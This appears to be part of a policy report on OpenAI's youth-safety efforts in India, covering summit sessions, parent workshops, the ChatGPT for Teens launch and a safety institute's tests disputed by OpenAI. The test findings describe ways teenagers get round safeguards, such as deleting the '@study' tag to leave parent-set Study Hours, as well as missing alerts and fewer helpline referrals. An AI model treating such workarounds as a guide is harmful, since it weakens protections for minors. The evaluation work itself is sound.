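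Fewer than five of the summit's more than 500 sessions dealt explicitly with children, according to *Artificial intelligence, real-world impact* (2026), a blog post by Childlight, a child safety institute that helped with one of those sessions. At another, the government's chief scientific adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, said nobody yet knows the long-term effects of growing up with AI companions. UNICEF's *Need for safe, inclusive and empowering AI framework for children* (2026) names speakers from Microsoft, Intel, Accenture and Capgemini at Sood's session, but none from OpenAI.

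The most detailed Indian proposals came from an expert group on child safety that the IT ministry had convened. Outlook India's *AI India Impact Summit* (2026) reports that the group wanted a national child safety observatory, a youth advisory council, a programme for piloting new safety tools and clearer law on AI-generated abuse material. A working group in the ministry was reviewing the proposals. The expert group's chairman, Gaurav Aggarwal of the software think tank iSPIRT, argued that the law should require companies to design for children's well-being, whereas the Blueprint leaves this to the companies.

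The declaration and these accounts of the child-safety sessions do not mention the Blueprint. OpenAI may have raised it in private meetings, but there is no sign that it affected what governments agreed to.

### Workshops for parents and a call for audits

In June 2026 OpenAI announced Open Dialogues, a series of workshops in Indian cities for parents, caregivers and teachers. Participants would discuss how young people use AI to learn and create, and how to set healthy limits. OpenAI would show them its parental controls and collect feedback on families' experiences. Outlook Business, which based its report on a company press release, gives no cities, dates, local partners or attendance figures, and does not say whether OpenAI will publish the feedback.

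Workshops suit India in some ways. A mother who never opens a settings menu might bring her phone to a workshop at a school, where someone could help her create a separate account for her son and explain why he shouldn't use hers. OpenAI staff could also learn which steps confuse people.

However, workshops reach few people. If each drew 100 parents, OpenAI would need 10,000 workshops to reach a million. Holding them in cities also leaves out rural families. The Blueprint promised to listen to teenagers, but they are not among the listed participants.

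The same month, OpenAI asked the G7 countries for stricter oversight than it had proposed in India. In a paper for their summit in Évian, France, it recommended yearly assessments of AI's risks and benefits for young people, independent audits to common standards, and government powers to enforce the rules. India attended the summit as a partner country and joined a declaration calling for stronger protection of under-18s online, according to The CSR Journal's *India Joins G7 Push for ‘Safety-by-Design’ Rules to Protect Children Online*.

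The paper does not mention India, but Indian officials could cite it in asking for an audit that tests ChatGPT on shared phones and in Hindi. OpenAI could hardly object if it thinks independent audits are essential.

### The launch of ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens for everyone it treats as under 18. The teen version is a mode of ordinary ChatGPT, so families do not need a separate app.

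OpenAI promoted the launch in India with an event and an advertising film. The actors Soha Ali Khan and Tisca Chopra appeared at the event with Pragya Misra, OpenAI's head of strategy and global affairs in India, and Chopra also starred in the film, according to Manifest Media's *ChatGPT introduces a new way for parents to connect with teens* (2026). OpenAI also released a "Parents' Guide to Learning with ChatGPT", which explains the teen mode and parental controls and advises parents on supporting their children's learning and building healthy habits.

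OpenAI combined new features with several that teenagers already had.

| Feature | What it does | New in August 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Study mode | Guides a pupil with hints and questions | No |
| Study Hours | Starts new chats in study mode at times that a teenager or linked parent chooses | Yes |
| Homework reminders | Suggest study mode when a teenager seems to want a finished assignment | Yes |
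| Reminders about private images | Ask a teenager to check a picture before uploading it | Yes |
| Teen introduction | Explains the learning and safety features to a new user | Yes |
| Linked accounts, quiet hours and self-harm alerts | Give parents some control and warn them of danger | No |
| Eating-disorder alerts | Warn a linked parent about signs of disordered eating | Yes, from 10 September |
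| Age prediction and content limits | Identify likely minors and restrict some replies | No, but with stricter rules on friendship and feelings |

The launch also included quizzes and interactive diagrams, which OpenAI did not describe as new. Most of the new features are for schoolwork. The main safety measures predate the launch, and many predate the Blueprint, so "ChatGPT for Teens" is partly a new name for the under-18 experience.

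OpenAI announced some features before they worked. The eating-disorder alerts came more than three weeks after the launch, and the Youth AI Safety Institute found that other features took more than four weeks. The institute also criticised OpenAI for not telling parents when each feature became available. A parent who linked accounts in August to get the promised alerts could easily have assumed the alerts were already on.

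IANS's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens with stronger safety and learning features* (2026) told Indian readers to expect more frequent reminders to take a break. In nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch, the institute's testers saw two reminders, each in a conversation of more than 150 messages. Testers who sent almost 400 prompts over three hours in separate chats saw none, so the reminders seem to depend on the length of a single chat, not on the total time a teenager spends on ChatGPT.

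### Whether the study tools help pupils learn

OpenAI gives the example of a teenager who asks for a quick answer to an algebra problem. ChatGPT asks how they want to approach it and then takes them through the steps. This could help a pupil with nobody to ask at home. OpenAI says its early evaluations of tools such as study mode showed promising gains in performance.

Torney and Radesky welcomed a separate experience for teenagers on the day of the launch but wanted evidence that it worked. They asked how easily a frustrated pupil could get round the homework reminder. They also found a mistake in one of OpenAI's own examples, a diagram of the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. Moving the sliders did not show how these quantities affect one another. A pupil new to the subject would probably not notice, and a slightly wrong diagram can mislead more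 than an obviously broken one.

The institute then tested the homework tools. Testers asked ChatGPT to complete a set of problems on Pythagoras' theorem and a history writing task, making 40 requests from a 13-year-old's account and 40 from a 17-year-old's. When study mode was off, the new reminder appeared in 91% of the runs, but ChatGPT completed the assignment in all 80. Before the launch, it had completed the assignment in about 80% of runs. The increase may have come from a new model rather than the teen mode.

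Study mode worked well when testers followed it. But ChatGPT offered a "Show me the answer" button in 43% of replies on the younger account and 90% on the older one. Testers could also leave a parent's Study Hours by deleting the "@study" tag from a message.

OpenAI told Axios that it intends teenagers to be able to leave study mode. Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, reports that the company consulted education experts and teenagers and decided to make Study Hours flexible rather than locked. This is reasonable for a 17-year-old who has tried a problem three times and would learn more from a full solution, but less suitable for a 13-year-old who wants to finish an essay in ten minutes. OpenAI could let parents choose between a reminder and a lock, or at least tell them on the settings screen that the teenager can switch study mode off.

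### OpenAI's reply to the October assessment

After two months of testing, the institute asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests showed that the safety features worked. OpenAI said the institute's tests did not reflect how the safeguards work in practice, and disputed the findings on alerts, age prediction and crisis helplines.

Testers created more than a dozen linked accounts and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour on each, but no parent's account received an alert. OpenAI replied that the parental controls had not finished activating during most of this testing, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press report. Activation takes about three hours. The institute found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer.

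OpenAI's objection is fair for the first group but does not explain the silence on the others. The institute should have published how many accounts were in each group. An older test account did receive two alerts after the launch, both within an hour of the conversations about those subjects, so the system can work quickly.

OpenAI replied that an age prediction can take up to two weeks, during which users get some extra content protections, though weaker ones than in the teen mode. The seven-day test with accounts registered to 19-year-olds therefore ended too early to show that ChatGPT would never have recognised the users as minors. But a 13-year-old who lies about their age may have to wait two weeks for the full protections.

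The two sides also disagree about helplines. When psychiatrists thought a message called for a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a helpline in 33% of its replies before the launch and 23% afterwards. For messages about depression, the share fell from 63% to 3%. But ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to involve a trusted adult more often, in 94% of replies, up from 87%. OpenAI said its own, larger dataset showed an increase in the helpline resources displayed to users under 18.

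Both findings could be true. The number of helplines displayed would rise if more teenagers used ChatGPT, even if it were less likely to show one in response to each message about depression. To settle the matter, OpenAI would need to publish the share of serious messages that led to a helpline, both before and after the launch.

Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, as ABC News notes, and the OpenAI Foundation supports the institute. Hostility to OpenAI is therefore unlikely to explain the harsh rating, though this support doesn't make the test methods any better.

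### Reactions in India

Indian readers heard about the assessment on the day it came out. Webindia123's *ChatGPT poses Unacceptable Risk to teens, finds Common Sense Media study* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, gave the main results but did not mention OpenAI's reply or that the institute had tested only American accounts.

An Indian Express article about the launch dealt more directly with India. It listed shared phones, missing email addresses and the consent rules of the DPDP Act as obstacles, according to SuperKalam's summary.

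OpenAI wrote about shared phones in the Blueprint but did not mention them in its launch announcement six months later. None of the new features described in the announcement lets two people use one account with different settings.

In the institute's tests, ChatGPT's replies about mental health also became harder to read after the launch, rising from about an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade level of American English on the same prompts. Some contained terms such as "electrolytes" and "phantosmia" (smelling something that isn't there). A 14-year-old in India who speaks Marathi at home and learns English at school might not understand from such a reply that they should see a doctor.

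Indian child-safety groups and young people had commented on AI in general before the launch. Childlight (2026) published a poll of young Indians shortly before the summit. Its chief operating officer, Zoe Lambourne, said the young people saw AI as powerful and beneficial but "not safe by default". Chitra Iyer, who runs the Indian child-protection organisation Space2Grow, wanted child protection built into design, regulation and enforcement.

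### The promised consultation and research

In the Blueprint, OpenAI promised to keep consulting Indian families and experts and to support independent research on teenagers' well-being. Open Dialogues is a step towards keeping the first promise. OpenAI could show what came of it by publishing what parents said and what it changed as a result. OpenAI also consulted teenagers about Study Hours, but Fried does not say whether any of them were Indian.

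OpenAI's best-documented research project in India is a collaboration with IIT Madras, an engineering university, to which it committed $500,000. The project studies how AI affects learning and teaching, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Unveils Learning Accelerator, India-First Initiative; Partners with IIT Madras, Others*. OpenAI announced it before the Blueprint, while still planning its first Indian office. The results could show whether tools like study mode help pupils, but not whether self-harm alerts arrive or teenagers come to depend on a chatbot.

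OpenAI has been more specific about such work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Its *Advancing youth safety in EMEA* names the organisations the company supports and describes their projects. For example, a British charity is evaluating how well chatbots direct people to crisis services, and an Italian child helpline is developing an AI-based well-being service for teenagers. The British project would be easy to adapt for India, with Tele-MANAS as the crisis service.
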